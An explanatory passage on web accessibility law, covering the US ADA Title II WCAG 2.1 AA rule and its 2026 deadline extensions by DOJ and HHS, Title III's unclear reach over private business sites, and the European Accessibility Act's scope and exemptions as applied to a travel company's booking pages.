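Whether a page conforms to WCAG depends on the page and the criteria. Legal compliance also depends on who the publisher is, which law applies, when that law takes effect and what exceptions it allows, so it can change even if the page does not.

A 2024 US rule under Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires state and local governments to make their web content and mobile apps meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA. In April 2026, four days before the first deadline, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postponed it by a year. In May, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) did the same for organizations that receive its funding.

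| Who has to comply | Original deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| State and local governments with at least 50,000 residents | April 24, 2026 | April 26, 2027 |
| Smaller governments and special districts | April 26, 2027 | April 26, 2028 |
| Recipients of HHS funding with at least 15 employees | May 11, 2026 | May 11, 2027 |
| Recipients of HHS funding with fewer than 15 employees | May 10, 2027 | May 10, 2028 |

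The Department of Justice's reasons for delaying the digital accessibility compliance dates include a congressman's view that generative AI can't reliably make science and mathematics materials accessible at scale without human oversight. The technical standard stayed the same, but the department intends to review the requirements further, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *DOJ extends digital accessibility compliance dates under Title II of the ADA*.

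The postponed rules don't directly cover a private travel company. Title III of the ADA forbids businesses open to the public from discriminating against disabled people, but its regulations set no WCAG level for business websites, and courts have disagreed about when Title III applies online. The Department of Justice began work on web rules for businesses and governments in 2010, withdrew its plans in 2017 and later resumed work only on the rules for governments. The government rule does cover content that public bodies provide through contractors, so a state university that offers the travel company's booking pages to its students may need those pages to conform.

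The European Union regulates such companies more directly. Since June 28, 2025, the European Accessibility Act has applied to many consumer services, including online sales and the websites of passenger transport companies. It requires websites to follow the same four principles as WCAG, but doesn't name a version of the guidelines. Member states enforce it through their own laws. Very small service companies are exempt, and others can argue that a requirement would impose a disproportionate burden. Public bodies have had to follow a separate directive since 2019, with later deadlines for older websites and for apps.

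The European Accessibility Act also exempts third-party content that a company does not fund, develop or control. The airline's seat picker might qualify. If it does, its unlabeled icons would make the results page fail WCAG but would not put the travel company in breach of the act. The exemption is much less likely to cover the cabin plan, because the company pays for the image generator and decides what to request from it.
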